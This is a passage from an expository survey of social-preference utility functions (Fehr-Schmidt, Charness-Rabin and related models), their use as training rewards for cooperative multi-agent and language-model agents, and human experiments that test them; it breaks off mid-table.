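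These estimates support social-welfare preferences less clearly than the counts of individual choices do. A simpler model, in which people care only about those who have less than they do, fits the data almost as well as the model with both ρ and σ. The estimates rule out a large average envy weight, but they don't establish that people value the payoffs of those ahead of them.

The standard errors are also calculated as if every decision were independent, but each participant made several, so the true uncertainty is larger. A single set of weights hides differences between people. In the games with one decision-maker, some choices fit only a ρ of at least 0.5, while others fit only a ρ below 0.2. Charness and Rabin point out that the estimates also depend on which games they included.

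### The two test problems

In Test 1, without θ, ρ has the same threshold as Fehr and Schmidt's β. Cooperating with a cooperator is at least as good as defecting when ρ is 0.4 or more. But σ can be positive, which Fehr and Schmidt's function doesn't allow. Against a defector, cooperating has a utility of 5σ and defecting has 1, so cooperating is at least as good when σ is 0.2 or more.

A player with ρ above 0.4 and σ above 0.2 cooperates whatever they expect the other to do, so a selfish partner can take 5 every time and leave them with nothing. If both players have ρ above 0.4 and σ below 0.2, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, as under Fehr and Schmidt's function. If both have ρ = σ = 0.3, each prefers to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector, so in the pure-strategy equilibria one player defects and the other cooperates.

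The estimated ρ of 0.424 is only about 1.6 standard errors above the first threshold, and the estimated σ is far below the second. A player with these weights would cooperate only if the other player's chance of cooperating is above 88 percent.

In Test 2, any player with σ above −0.25, which corresponds to an envy weight below 0.25, takes the larger payoffs. The estimated average player does this even if the other player has misbehaved. Charness and Grosskopf gave 108 people a similar choice, and only 12 percent took 600 for each player over 625 for themselves and 1,200 for the other.

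### Using θ to limit exploitation

An agent with ρ = 0.55 and σ = 0.25 always cooperates in Test 1. If θ = 0.1 and an unprovoked defection counts as misbehaviour, these weights fall to 0.45 and 0.15 after its partner defects. Cooperating with the defector is then worth 0.75 and defecting is worth 1, so the agent defects. It still cooperates with a partner that has returned to cooperation, because 0.45 is above the first threshold.

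A partner that moves first gets 1 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so even a selfish partner should learn to cooperate. Any θ between 0.05 and 0.15 produces this behaviour. With a larger θ, the agent would refuse to cooperate for as long as its partner's earlier misbehaviour counted, even if the partner had improved. In Test 2, the agent would still take the larger payoffs unless θ was above 0.5.

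The training program also needs a rule for what counts as misbehaviour. Charness and Rabin classified A's moves themselves and identified ten games in which letting B choose violated social-welfare preferences. A program could similarly list the other agent's available actions, calculate which one an agent with weight λ* on social welfare would choose, and mark the other agent as misbehaving if it chose something more selfish.

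This rule doesn't punish every refusal to make a sacrifice. In the working paper, Charness and Rabin consider a proposer who offers 200 and keeps 800. If the alternative was 200 for the proposer and 800 for the responder, a disinterested observer would have no reason to prefer it, so the proposer has done nothing wrong. If the alternative was 700 for the proposer and 1,300 for the responder, both the lower payoff and the total would have been much higher, so the responder has good reason to object. They argue that under Falk and Fischbacher's model the proposer would be blameless in the second case too, because the alternative would have left the proposer behind the responder. Charness and Rabin's own estimates were much the same under either definition of misbehaviour, so the data don't show which one people use.

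The rule may also need an estimate of what the other agent expected, as Rabin's model does. When A gives up 550 for each player and expects B to choose 750 for A and 375 for B, the total rises by 25 but the minimum falls by 175. A's move then lowers social welfare only if δ is above 1/8. If A instead expects B to choose 400 for each player, the move lowers social welfare at any δ. The designer therefore has to choose a standard for δ as well as λ*.

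If the program marks every defection, an agent that retaliates against a defector by defecting will also be marked, and the two may keep punishing each other. The appendix model avoids this because its standard for each player's conduct depends on the demerits that the others already have. In code, this means comparing the agent with a decent agent that has also reduced its concern for the defector.

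In a game such as Cleanup, the program can't list every policy an agent might have followed. A designer could instead train a reference agent on the social-welfare reward and mark any other agent whose behaviour produces much less welfare than the reference agent would have produced from the same position. The designer would also have to decide how long a mark lasts, which doesn't matter in Charness and Rabin's games because they end after a single exchange.

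## Agents rewarded for total welfare or for the worst-off

Charness and Rabin's function has four parts: a player's own payoff, the total payoff, the lowest payoff and a reaction to misbehaviour. Researchers have trained agents on rewards that contain one or more of the first three, although they mostly did not take these rewards from Charness and Rabin. Nobody seems to have trained an agent on the whole function.

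### Prosocial agents in stag hunts

In a stag hunt, two players each choose whether to hunt a stag or forage for mushrooms. Foraging is safe. Hunting pays well if both players hunt and badly for a player who hunts alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, trained agents on games like this one, varying the payoff for hunting alone:

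| | B hunts | B forages |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| A forages | 1, −2 | 1, 1 |

For selfish players, hunting together and foraging together are both equilibria, whereas cooperation in Test 1 is not. With these payoffs, a selfish player hunts only if the chance that the other will hunt is at least 75 percent, so learners that start out unsure of each other tend to settle on foraging.

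Peysakhovich and Lerer's agents instead maximise

(1 − ρ)π_i + ρπ_j,

which is Charness and Rabin's two-player function with σ equal to ρ and no θ. (They write the weight as α.) It contains the agent's own payoff and, at ρ = 0.5, amounts to half the total. It gives no extra weight to the lowest payoff and has no reciprocity.

In the game above, this reward lowers the required chance to 75(1 − ρ) percent, or 37.5 percent at ρ = 0.5. The abandoned hunter's −2 now counts against foraging, and the forager's 1 offsets part of the loss from hunting alone. A Fehr-Schmidt player with α = 1 and β = 0.6 needs a chance of 68 percent, because guilt makes abandoning a hunter less attractive but envy makes hunting alone worse.

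Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that a higher ρ for either player widens the range of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting. A designer who controls only one agent can therefore raise that agent's own long-run payoff by also rewarding it for its partner's payoff. Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly keep ρ at or below 0.5, because above that level an agent may accept a loss larger than its partner's gain.

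The effect of one prosocial agent depends on its position in the group. Peysakhovich and Lerer placed five agents in a star network, where four played only with the central one. Making the central agent prosocial made the whole group much more likely to hunt. When all five played with each other, one prosocial agent had little influence.

In another game, five agents each chose an effort from 0 to 5 and received a multiple of the lowest effort in the group, minus their own effort. Even groups of only prosocial agents coordinated poorly. An agent that works harder than the others lowers its own payoff and benefits nobody while the lowest effort stays the same, so the reward gives no agent a reason to raise its effort first.

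Peysakhovich and Lerer also tested games with many steps. In one, an agent that picked a young plant received a reward of 1, while waiting for the plant to mature gave both agents 2. If a prosocial agent waited, its selfish partner easily learned to wait too. In a grid version of the stag hunt, making only one agent prosocial helped little. The stag chased the nearest agent, and early in training that agent usually met the stag alone and learned to avoid it. Making both agents prosocial worked better, because each then also had a reason to keep its partner from facing the stag alone.

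All of this depends on the partner adapting. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge that a selfish agent does better against a partner that won't learn to hunt, and that others can exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma.

### The lazy agent problem

In a larger group, a designer could give every agent the group's total as its reward. This is Charness and Rabin's social welfare with δ = 0 and λ = 1, without reciprocity, so it puts no extra weight on an agent's own payoff or on the lowest payoff. It removes the conflict between individual and group interest, but it creates the lazy agent problem, in which some agents learn to do little because the others' work earns them reward anyway.

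Suppose six agents together collect about 30 apples per game, with random swings of 5 either way. A seventh agent that starts working and collects 2 apples raises its reward from about 30 to about 32. This difference is smaller than the random swings, so the agent needs many games to learn that working helps. If it happens to stand still during a good game, the learning algorithm makes standing still more likely. An agent whose early attempts get in the others' way may even learn to stay out of their way.

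Xu and colleagues studied a version of Cleanup with seven agents. When every agent learned from the group's total reward, two agents harvested while the others cleaned the river or did nothing. The group's harvest levelled off at around 40 apples per game. The Gini coefficient was close to 0.8, where 0 means equal shares and 0.86 is the maximum for seven agents.

The low harvest and the inequality have different causes. If more work would raise the total, idleness isn't the best policy under this reward, so the low harvest is a failure of learning. The inequality can persist even when learning succeeds, as it did among the benevolent agents of Mohamed and colleagues, because the total is the same whoever eats the apples.

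### From the total towards the minimum

Wei and colleagues replaced the total with a formula that a designer can bend towards the minimum. They presented it at the AAMAS conference in 2022 in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, and a preprint followed in July 2026. For two agents, the reward is

U_i = [aR_i^q + (1 − a)R_j^q]^(1/q),

where R_i and R_j are the agents' returns, a is the weight on the agent's own return, and q is a number no greater than 1 that controls the aversion to inequality. (The paper uses α and ρ for a and q.) Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function.

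If both returns are 5, the formula gives 5 for every q. If they are 9 and 1, which also total 10, the result depends on q. The table uses a = 0.5.

| q | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | close to 0 | −1 | −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of returns of 9 and 1 | 5 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.07 |

The formula used by Wei and colleagues ignores inequality at q = 1, where it is a weighted sum, though they mistakenly give this value as q = 0. As q approaches 0, the formula becomes a geometric mean, which is much lower for payoffs of 9 and 1 than for 5 and 5. As q falls far below 0, it approaches the minimum. The reward therefore combines the agent's own payoff with a measure that can range from the total to the minimum, but it does not include reciprocity. Charness and Rabin cover the same range with the parameter δ.

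The formula can't handle negative returns, so Wei and colleagues apply it separately to gains and losses, then subtract the result for losses from the result for gains. For losses, this makes the reward higher when the same total is shared less equally. With q = 0.2 and a = 0.5, losses of 9 and 1 give a reward of −3.4, while losses of 5 each give −5. In a game with heavy fines, the reward can therefore be higher when one agent bears most of the losses.

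Each return is the discounted sum of the rewards an agent receives from the current step onwards. Unlike the smoothed past rewards that Hughes and colleagues used, these returns add the apples that an agent's partner eats later to the value of cleaning now.

Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in Cleanup with a cleaning beam that failed half the time. Their own agents used a = 0.3 and q = 0.2, so they gave their partner's return more weight than their own. These are the averages over ten runs for each reward:

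| Reward | Joint reward per step | Equality of rewards | Equality of cleaning | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues' formula | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 9 |
| Average of both agents' rewards | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 2 |
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |

Setting a = 0.5 and q = 1 in the formula averages both agents' rewards. In all ten runs with these settings, one agent cleaned and the other ate most of the apples. The pairs cleaned almost as often as those trained with a = 0.3 and q = 0.2, but earned about 40 percent less. The inequity-averse pairs shared their rewards fairly evenly and cleaned little. Wei and colleagues explain that inequity aversion mainly led the free-rider to leave some apples for its partner, which reduced the gap in rewards without producing more apples. Their own agents did less well with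 a reliable beam, and both cleaned in only six of ten runs.

In Harvest, with q raised to 0.6, Wei and colleagues' agents earned 0.72 per step and kept harvesting at a steady rate until the end. The agents that averaged their rewards earned 0.58, selfish agents 0.49 and inequity-averse agents 0.43. Equality was at least 0.88 under every reward. These results come from only one random seed, so the ranking could partly be luck.

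They then varied one parameter at a time. In Cleanup, lowering a from 0.9 to 0.1 made the agents clean more, but at the lowest values rewards and work became very unequal. Lowering q from 1 to −0.2 hardly changed the amount of cleaning, but the agents shared both the cleaning and the rewards more evenly. In Harvest, pairs with high values of a did well early in training and then got worse, while a low enough value prevented the decline. In groups of five, varying q between 1 and −1 made no clear difference. Performance improved at q = −10, which is almost a pure concern for the worst-off, but it still declined during training.

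In these games, concern for the partner's return led agents to produce the public good, and aversion to inequality affected who did the work. The effect of using future returns is less clear, because Wei and colleagues didn't test their formula with past rewards. They also report that their agents seldom fined free-riders, which leaves a group with little protection against a selfish newcomer.

### Rewarding proportional gains

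The fair objective that Xu and colleagues proposed in February 2026 uses logarithms of the agents' payoffs:

log π_i + w Σ_j log π_j,

where the sum covers the other agents and w is the weight on them. (They write w as α.) With w = 1, every agent maximises the product of all the payoffs, which ranks outcomes in the same way as Wei and colleagues' formula with equal weights and q close to 0. The objective combines an agent's own payoff with a measure of welfare that lies between the total and the minimum. It has no reciprocity.

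Under this objective, doubling a poor agent's payoff counts as much as doubling a rich one's. The learning rule does this by dividing each agent's gain by the return that agent expects from the whole game. An extra apple therefore counts ten times as much for an agent that expects 2 apples as for one that expects 20.

The logarithms need positive payoffs, so suppose a designer adds 1 to every payoff in Test 1. Defecting against a cooperator then raises the defector's payoff from 4 to 6 and lowers the other player's from 4 to 1. Xu and colleagues show that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when w is at least the logarithm of the first ratio divided by the logarithm of the second, or

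log(6/4)/log(4/1) ≈ 0.29.

An altruist who weighs the payoffs themselves needs a w of at least 2/3. If a designer adds 10 to every payoff instead of 1, the threshold for the logarithmic reward rises to 0.55, while the altruist's stays at 2/3. In Test 2, both agents choose the larger payoffs at any w of zero or more.

With w = 1, the fair objective largely solved the lazy agent problem in the seven-agent Cleanup game. The group collected about 120 apples per game, three times as many as with the total reward, and all seven agents ate similar amounts. Xu and colleagues suggest that dividing by expected returns reduces how much other agents' rewards affect what each agent learns, and that the concern for fairness encourages agents to explore when an imbalance appears.

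They also trained groups with different values of w. Groups did best at w = 0.7 and worst at w = 1. At w = 0.2, the harvest fell because the agents were too selfish to coordinate the cleaning. So agents also learned better when their own reward had extra weight. Agents trained on the total reward might have benefited from the same change, but Xu and colleagues compared the two objectives only at w = 1.

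Their games lasted just 100 steps. They acknowledge that apples grew back too quickly for seven agents to compete much, and they have no proof that the learning converges to an equilibrium.

### When concern for others sustains cooperation

A player's willingness to cooperate can depend on what it expects from the other player as well as on how much it cares about the other's payoff. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, analyses this in a prisoner's dilemma where each player has the altruist's utility, π_i + wπ_j, and neither knows the other's w. This utility has no term for the minimum payoff or for reciprocity.

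Hashidate proves that a player cooperates when their own w reaches a cutoff, which depends only on the payoffs and on p, the chance they give the other player of cooperating. In Test 1, the cutoff is (1 + p)/(4 − p):

| Expected chance of cooperation | Lowest w at which a player cooperates |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.43 |
| 100% | 0.67 |

In Test 1, defecting gains a player 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so an altruist needs a stronger concern for others to cooperate with a cooperator. Trusting the other player to cooperate therefore makes an altruist less likely to cooperate, but it makes an inequity-averse player more likely to.

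Hashidate shows that when a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector, as in Test 1, there is only one symmetric equilibrium, in which both players use the same cutoff. If the players' weights are evenly spread between 0.25 and 0.67, about 54 percent of players cooperate.

When defecting gains a player more against a defector than against a cooperator, players who expect more cooperation need less weight on total welfare to cooperate themselves. The same population can then have several equilibria. In Hashidate's example, mutual cooperation pays each player 1 and mutual defection pays 0, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 and the cooperator gets −2. If the players' weights are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, everyone cooperates in one equilibrium and nobody does in the other. The equilibrium without cooperation is fragile in this example.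 If players begin by expecting half the others to cooperate, 60 percent of them do, and as they raise their expectations, more cooperate. This would help learning agents, which often start with roughly random choices.

Hashidate also considers players who doubt their own estimate of how altruistic others are and guard against being wrong. A player with too little confidence in the estimate acts as if the partner is probably not altruistic enough, even if the estimate was favourable. Hashidate concludes that doubt can destroy cooperation. This follows where trust lowers the cutoff, but in Test 1 the cutoff rule implies the opposite, because an altruist who expects less cooperation needs a smaller w to cooperate. A separate result, for players who know each other's weights, can't be right as printed, because it makes a player's cooperation depend on the partner's altruism, yet a selfish player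 gains by defecting however altruistic the partner is.

### Training preferences into language models

A language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, can play a game by reading the rules and writing down a choice. Developers can change these choices by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a narrower task. They can't train it on every situation it will meet, so it matters whether a preference trained in one game carries over to others.

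In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant and colleagues, who designed the equality reward described earlier, used moral rewards to fine-tune language models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One reward was utilitarian, consisting only of the players' total payoff, and another was based on rules of conduct. The trained models also applied their moral framework in similar games. *MoralReason* (2025) questions how much this proves, because the training was long and the test games closely resembled the training game.

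Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used worked examples in place of rewards. They calculated the best choices under two utility functions in a sequential prisoner's dilemma and two other games, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on these choices and the reasoning behind them. One function was selfish. The other, *homo moralis*, combines a player's own payoff with a Kantian concern for what would happen if everyone acted the same way. In its standard form, it is

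(1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player did the same.

This reward function doesn't include the total payoff, the minimum payoff or reciprocity, but it can still produce cooperation. In Test 1, a player with κ of at least 0.5 cooperates whatever the other does, because each player would get 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o cooperated too readily and responded little to changes in the payoffs. After fine-tuning, the selfish and moral versions both followed their utility functions more closely in the three games. Lu and colleagues then tested them on two unfamiliar problems, the first of which concerned self-driving cars that must choose whom to save in an accident. Both versions favoured saving more lives, but the selfish one was less willing to buy such a car when family members would be at risk, while the moral one gave the same answer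 whoever the passengers were.

In the second problem, two firms repeatedly set prices. When the prompt encouraged collusion, the original GPT-4o charged almost as much as a monopolist would. The selfish version charged less and the moral version charged the least, but all three stayed above the competitive price. When the prompt encouraged competition, the selfish version charged the competitive price and the moral version charged well below it.

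The training affected behaviour outside the original games, but the prices don't fit the *homo moralis* formula if the two firms are the only players. Both firms earn more when both charge more, so an agent that considers what would happen if the other firm did the same should charge more. The moral version may have learned a broader idea of fairness that includes customers. If so, a designer can't predict its behaviour in a new setting by solving for the best choice under the formula.

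### Preferences estimated from language models' choices

Researchers can also estimate the utility function that best explains a model's choices. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) studied attitudes to risk by asking twelve models to choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk. All twelve were risk-averse, to different degrees, and ranked the investments consistently. But the strength of a preference could change when an option moved to another place in the list, or when the researchers added a clearly inferior third option. They also fine-tuned one model to a chosen level of risk aversion with high precision. The study did not measure concern for others, but a model that is close to indifferent between sharing and keeping might be just as sensitive to the wording of a prompt.

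Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated social preferences. Their utility function has weights on money, on the payoff gap between two players and on an environmental outcome. A further number, h, is the share of the money weight that goes to the other player's payoff. If g is the weight on the gap divided by the weight on money, the part that concerns payoffs is Charness and Rabin's two-player function without θ:

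ρ = h + g and σ = h − g.

Abels and colleagues tested Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 with 15 sets of questions on matters such as how to divide money with someone else. They adapted ten sets from earlier research and wrote five themselves. The models also played three social dilemmas for up to five rounds against a scripted partner whose rule they knew. The statistical method allowed for mistakes, short-sighted planning and a habit of repeating the last move, so that these wouldn't be mistaken for selfishness.

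Without instructions about what to value, all three models had h near 0.5 and g near 0 on the questions, so ρ and σ were both about 0.5, as for a player who maximises the total payoff. In the games, h and g were both near 0, as for a selfish player. Charness and Rabin's human subjects fell between these extremes when ahead, with ρ at 0.42, but when behind they had σ close to 0. The estimates from the questions predicted the final round of the games badly, because the models earned more for themselves than those estimates implied.

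Knowing the partner's rule may have made the games look like puzzles with a best answer, which could explain some of the gap. Even so, a developer who tests a model's generosity only with questions about dividing money could greatly overestimate it. The developer would learn more from testing the model in another game, because estimates from one dilemma partly predicted choices in the others.

Abels and colleagues also instructed the models to adopt particular preferences, which worked fairly well. When the instructions specified an h of 0, the average estimate in the games was 0.05, and when they specified 1, it was 0.93. Instructions about other preferences worked less reliably. Models told to care only about the environment had an estimated environmental weight of 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another.

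*General Social Agents* (2025) comes closest to building agents on Charness and Rabin's theory, but it uses prompts instead of a training reward. The paper bases its prompts on the theory's social preferences and adjusts a group of language-model agents to match human choices in Charness and Rabin's dictator games. It then tests the agents on the two-player games from the same experiments. It also compares them with agents whose prompts have no basis in theory, to show the pitfalls of tuning such prompts.

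## Human experiments that tell the models apart

Charness and Rabin's games separated some of the motives that could lead a responder to reject an ultimatum offer. Other economists have designed choices for which the models predict different behavior, or tested the same people in several games to see whether their weights stay the same.

### Inequality against the total and the minimum

At Humboldt University in Berlin, Engelmann and Strobel, in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (2004), asked 406 first-year students of economics and business to choose one of three ways to divide money among three people. Each student made a single choice. In most of the games the chooser's own payoff was the same under every option, so a selfish student had no reason to prefer one. These are five of the games, with payoffs in German marks:

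| Game | Chooser | Others under A | Others under B | Others under C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap transfer | 10 | 17 and 9 | 18 and 5 | 19 and 1 |
| Costly transfer | 12 | 21 and 3 | 17 and 4 | 13 and 5 |
| Envy | 8 | 16 and 5 | 13 and 3 | 10 and 1 |
| Rich chooser | 12 | 11 and 2 | 8 and 3 | 5 and 4 |
| Poor chooser | 4 | 14 and 5 | 11 and 6 | 8 and 7 |

The next table shows which option each motive favours and what the students chose.

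| Game | Largest total | Highest minimum | Fehr-Schmidt | ERC | Chose A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap transfer | A | A | A | C | 87%, 7%, 7% |
| Costly transfer | A | C | C | A | 40%, 17%, 43% |
| Envy | A | A | C | B | 70%, 27%, 3% |
| Rich chooser | A | C | A | A | 27%, 20%, 53% |
| Poor chooser | A | no difference | C | C | 60%, 7%, 33% |

In the two transfer games, the chooser has the middle payoff and can move money from the richest person to the poorest. Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts the transfer because it narrows both gaps. ERC predicts no transfer because making one moves the chooser's share further from one third. Over the two games, 65 percent of students chose Fehr and Schmidt's option and 23 percent chose ERC's. But Fehr and Schmidt's model makes this prediction however much money the transfer wastes, and the percentage of students who chose the transfer fell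 from 87 in one game to 43 in the other, where the richest person had to lose 8 for the poorest to gain 2.

The envy game provides stronger evidence against both models. Option A pays both of the other people more than option C does. A Fehr-Schmidt chooser still prefers C, because it reduces the richer person's lead by 6 while increasing the chooser's own lead over the poorer person by only 4. One student in 30 chose C. In another version, choosing A cost the chooser 2 of the 9 marks available under C, and 77 percent still chose A.

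Fehr and Schmidt's model and ERC make the same prediction when the chooser is the richest or the poorest of the three, but most students did the opposite. Rich choosers tended to help the poorest person even though this increased inequality. Most poor choosers let the richest person keep 14, although another option would have narrowed the gap at no cost to themselves.

The students chose before they knew whether they would be the chooser, which might have made them think harder about the other roles. Engelmann and Strobel therefore repeated two of the games with people who knew their role. The share who chose the option with the largest total payoff fell by about a sixth, which could be due to chance.

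They also pooled the 406 choices in a regression. The odds of a student choosing an option rose by about half for every extra mark it gave the poorest person, and by almost a quarter for every extra mark in the total. Envy and guilt had no significant effect. But when Engelmann and Strobel left the poorest person's payoff out of the regression, inequity aversion seemed to have a strong effect. Researchers who don't measure concern for the poorest can therefore mistake it for a dislike of inequality.

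Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, found a flaw in this regression. With three people, the chooser's total gap to richer people (envy) minus the total gap to poorer people (guilt) always equals the total payoff minus three times the chooser's own payoff. The regression therefore can't include all four quantities, and the result depends on which one the researcher leaves out. Envy and guilt are insignificant if own payoff is left out, the total is insignificant if guilt is left out, and envy becomes highly significant if the total is left out. The participants' choices are therefore better evidence than the regression.

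### Economics students and everyone else

Fehr and colleagues also objected to the choice of participants. People who choose to study economics may already care more than others about the total payoff, and they learn in their first semester that efficiency is desirable. Fehr and colleagues repeated the poor-chooser game in Munich and Zurich with economics students and other people.

| Participants | A (largest total) | B | C (least inequality) |
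|---|---|---|---|
| Economics students, Berlin (original study) | 60% | 7% | 33% |
| Economics students, Munich | 58% | 15% | 28% |
| Economics students, Zurich | 53% | 16% | 31% |
| Other students, Munich | 25% | 20% | 54% |
| Other students, Zurich | 22% | 22% | 56% |
| Other students and bank employees, Zurich | 33% | 15% | 52% |

They found the same pattern in a variant of the costly-transfer game. Across both games, economists were about 25 percentage points less likely than other participants to choose the most equal option, and women were about 10 points more likely than men to choose it. Left-wing and right-wing participants made similar choices.

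Engelmann and Strobel (2007) point out in a later survey, *Preferences over Income Distributions*, that Charness and Rabin had no economics students in their Berkeley sessions and still found strong support for concern about the total and the minimum. They also describe a study by Kamas and Preston in which the differences between fields of study seemed to come mostly from gender. Gender can't fully explain the results from Munich and Zurich, because Fehr and colleagues controlled for it and the difference remained.

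The original study therefore overstates how much people in general care about the total. However, the new results aren't clear evidence of envy. In the poor-chooser game, option C takes 6 from the person with 14 and gives 2 to the person with 5. Someone who thinks a mark matters at least three times as much to the poorer of these two would choose C even if they didn't mind inequality itself. Fehr and colleagues didn't repeat the envy game or the rich-chooser game. They accept that their model can explain the envy game only if it drops the assumption that α is at least β and makes the penalties nonlinear.

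### Concern for people other than the poorest

Cox and Sadiraj tested Charness and Rabin's model in a similar way. In each of two games, a dictator chose payoffs for three other people and received $10 whatever the choice.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game with a fixed minimum | 0, 6, 6 | 0, 15, 15 | 0, 2, 33 |
| Share choosing it | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| Game with a fixed total | 0, 15, 15 | 3, 12, 15 | 4, 5, 21 |
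| Share choosing it | 6% | 88% | 6% |

Anyone who puts any weight on the total should choose option 3 in the game with a fixed minimum, and anyone who puts any weight on the minimum should choose it in the game with a fixed total. Hardly anyone did in either game, probably because option 3 takes so much from the second-poorest recipient. In the game with a fixed total, that person loses 7 compared with option 2 so that the poorest can gain 1. Engelmann and Strobel found in five-player games that people are similarly reluctant to help the poorest when the second-poorest loses a lot as a result.

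When the minimum is fixed, Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts option 1, while ERC predicts option 2, which 70 percent chose. ERC predicts option 2 because it gives the dictator exactly a quarter of $40, which is ERC's ideal share. Cox and Sadiraj state incorrectly that both inequality models predict option 1. When the total is fixed, ERC predicts indifference and Fehr and Schmidt's model correctly predicts option 2. These two games are therefore evidence mainly against Charness and Rabin's formula, and weaker evidence against the inequality models than Cox and Sadiraj claim.

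Their alternative is a model of "egocentric altruism". For two people it is

U_i = [(1 − w)π_i^q + wπ_j^q]^(1/q),

where q is between 0 and 1, and w is at least as large when i is ahead as when i is behind. (They write w as θ and q as α.) It has the same form as the reward that Wei and colleagues used in Cleanup, except that the weight can change at equality. Because q is below 1, each extra dollar counts for less as a person gets richer. With q = 0.5 and equal weights, two recipients with 15 each contribute 7.7, while recipients with 2 and 33 contribute 7.2.

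Cox and Sadiraj then changed the game in which every dollar given was tripled and 19 of 30 dictators had given money. Both players again started with $10, but dictators could now also take up to $5 from the other player. Only 3 of 32 dictators gave anything, while 22 took money, 18 of them the full $5.

A fixed utility function can produce this reversal, but not easily. With the simple altruist's utility, π_i + wπ_j, giving everything is best in the original game if w is above 1/3, and taking $5 is best in the new one if w is below 3/7. The reversal would therefore require many dictators to have weights between 1/3 and 3/7. Egocentric altruism allows a wider range because its indifference curves favour moderate gifts.

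An experiment by Bardsley, which Engelmann and Strobel describe in their survey, is a problem for every model based only on outcomes. Some dictators could only give money and others could only take it, starting from the same amounts. Under these models, anyone willing to give should take nothing when they can only take. But the share of dictators who gave was larger than the share who took nothing. The available options apparently affected what dictators considered fair.

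### The same offer with different alternatives

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher studied how the proposer's alternatives affect responders in "mini-ultimatum games", where the proposer could make only two offers. One was always 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder, and the other varied from game to game. The table shows how often responders rejected 8-2 and the kindness that Rabin's formula assigns to that offer if the proposer expects the responder to accept either offer.

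| Proposer's alternative to 8-2 | Responders who rejected 8-2 | Rabin's kindness of offering 8-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5-5 | 44% | −0.5 |
| 2-8 | 27% | −0.5 |
| None | 18% | 0 |
| 10-0 | 9% | +0.5 |

Fehr and Schmidt's model and ERC depend only on payoffs, and a responder who faces 8-2 chooses between the same payoffs in every game. With a suitable mix of people, either model can match one of the four rejection rates, but it then predicts that rate for all four games, even with different weights or curved penalties.

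Rabin's model correctly predicts more rejections when the proposer could have been more generous. But it measures kindness only within the range of available offers, so it treats a proposer who turned down 5-5 the same as one who turned down 2-8. Responders rejected much less often when the only alternative was 2-8, which would have left the proposer with the small share. The model also gives responders no reason to reject when the proposer had no choice, but 18 percent of them still rejected.

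Charness and Rabin's model can distinguish a 5-5 alternative from a 2-8 one. Choosing 8-2 over 5-5 lowers the minimum from 5 to 2, which counts as misbehaviour. Choosing 8-2 over 2-8 changes neither the minimum nor the total, so it does not. But the model accounts only for misbehaviour, not for good behaviour, so it predicts the same rejection rate in the last three rows, where the observed rate falls from 27 to 9 percent. Falk and Fischbacher's formula, which combines unequal outcomes with intentions, fits the overall pattern better.

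It is less certain how much people dislike the outcome itself, because nobody in Charness and Rabin's experiment destroyed the money when no proposer had chosen the split.

### Whether a person's weights carry over to other games

If α and β describe a person, then weights measured in one game should predict what the same person does in another. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) tested this with four games. To measure β, they had dictators choose repeatedly between £20 for themselves with nothing for the recipient, and £x for each, where x ranged from 0 to 20. Taking the £20 has a utility of 20 − 20β, so a dictator who is indifferent at x has

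β = 1 − x/20.

Someone who switches to the equal split at £8 has a β of 0.6. The researchers measured α from the lowest ultimatum offer each person would accept, using Fehr and Schmidt's acceptance threshold.

In the working-paper version, 61 of 72 participants switched consistently, and their switching points covered the whole range from 0 to 20. Engelmann and Strobel report that 38 percent of participants had a β larger than their α, which Fehr and Schmidt's model rules out. The researchers then compared these weights with the same people's choices in a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Inequity aversion predicted group behaviour fairly well but individual behaviour much less well.

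Measuring α from ultimatum rejections may partly explain this result. An α measured this way includes some reciprocity, so it may not predict what the person does when nobody has behaved badly.

But weights can also be unstable when intentions play no part. Kamas and Preston gave people ten three-person dictator games like Engelmann and Strobel's. About two thirds of them were consistent with one broad motive across all ten games: 27 percent with inequality aversion, 25 percent with concern for the total payoff and the lowest payoff, and 14 percent with selfishness. Yet for about three quarters of the inequality-averse group, α had to be larger than β to explain their choices in some games and smaller in others, so no single pair of weights fit all their choices.

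Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019) sorted people into types instead of relying on a separate estimate for each person. They used a function like Charness and Rabin's, with weights for being ahead and behind and additional terms for reciprocity. About 40 percent of participants were strongly altruistic, about 50 percent moderately altruistic, and about 10 percent disliked being behind. None of the three types was purely selfish, and reciprocity mattered less than outcomes. The types were stable over time and predicted behaviour in other games about as well as individual estimates did. A person's broad type may therefore stay the same across games even if the exact weights change.

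### How large the weights are

The averages in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis support Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that envy is stronger than guilt. They don't show that it holds for each person. Other estimates in the same units differ mostly over envy:

| Estimate | Guilt weight β | Envy weight α |
|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 distribution, average | 0.315 | 0.85 |
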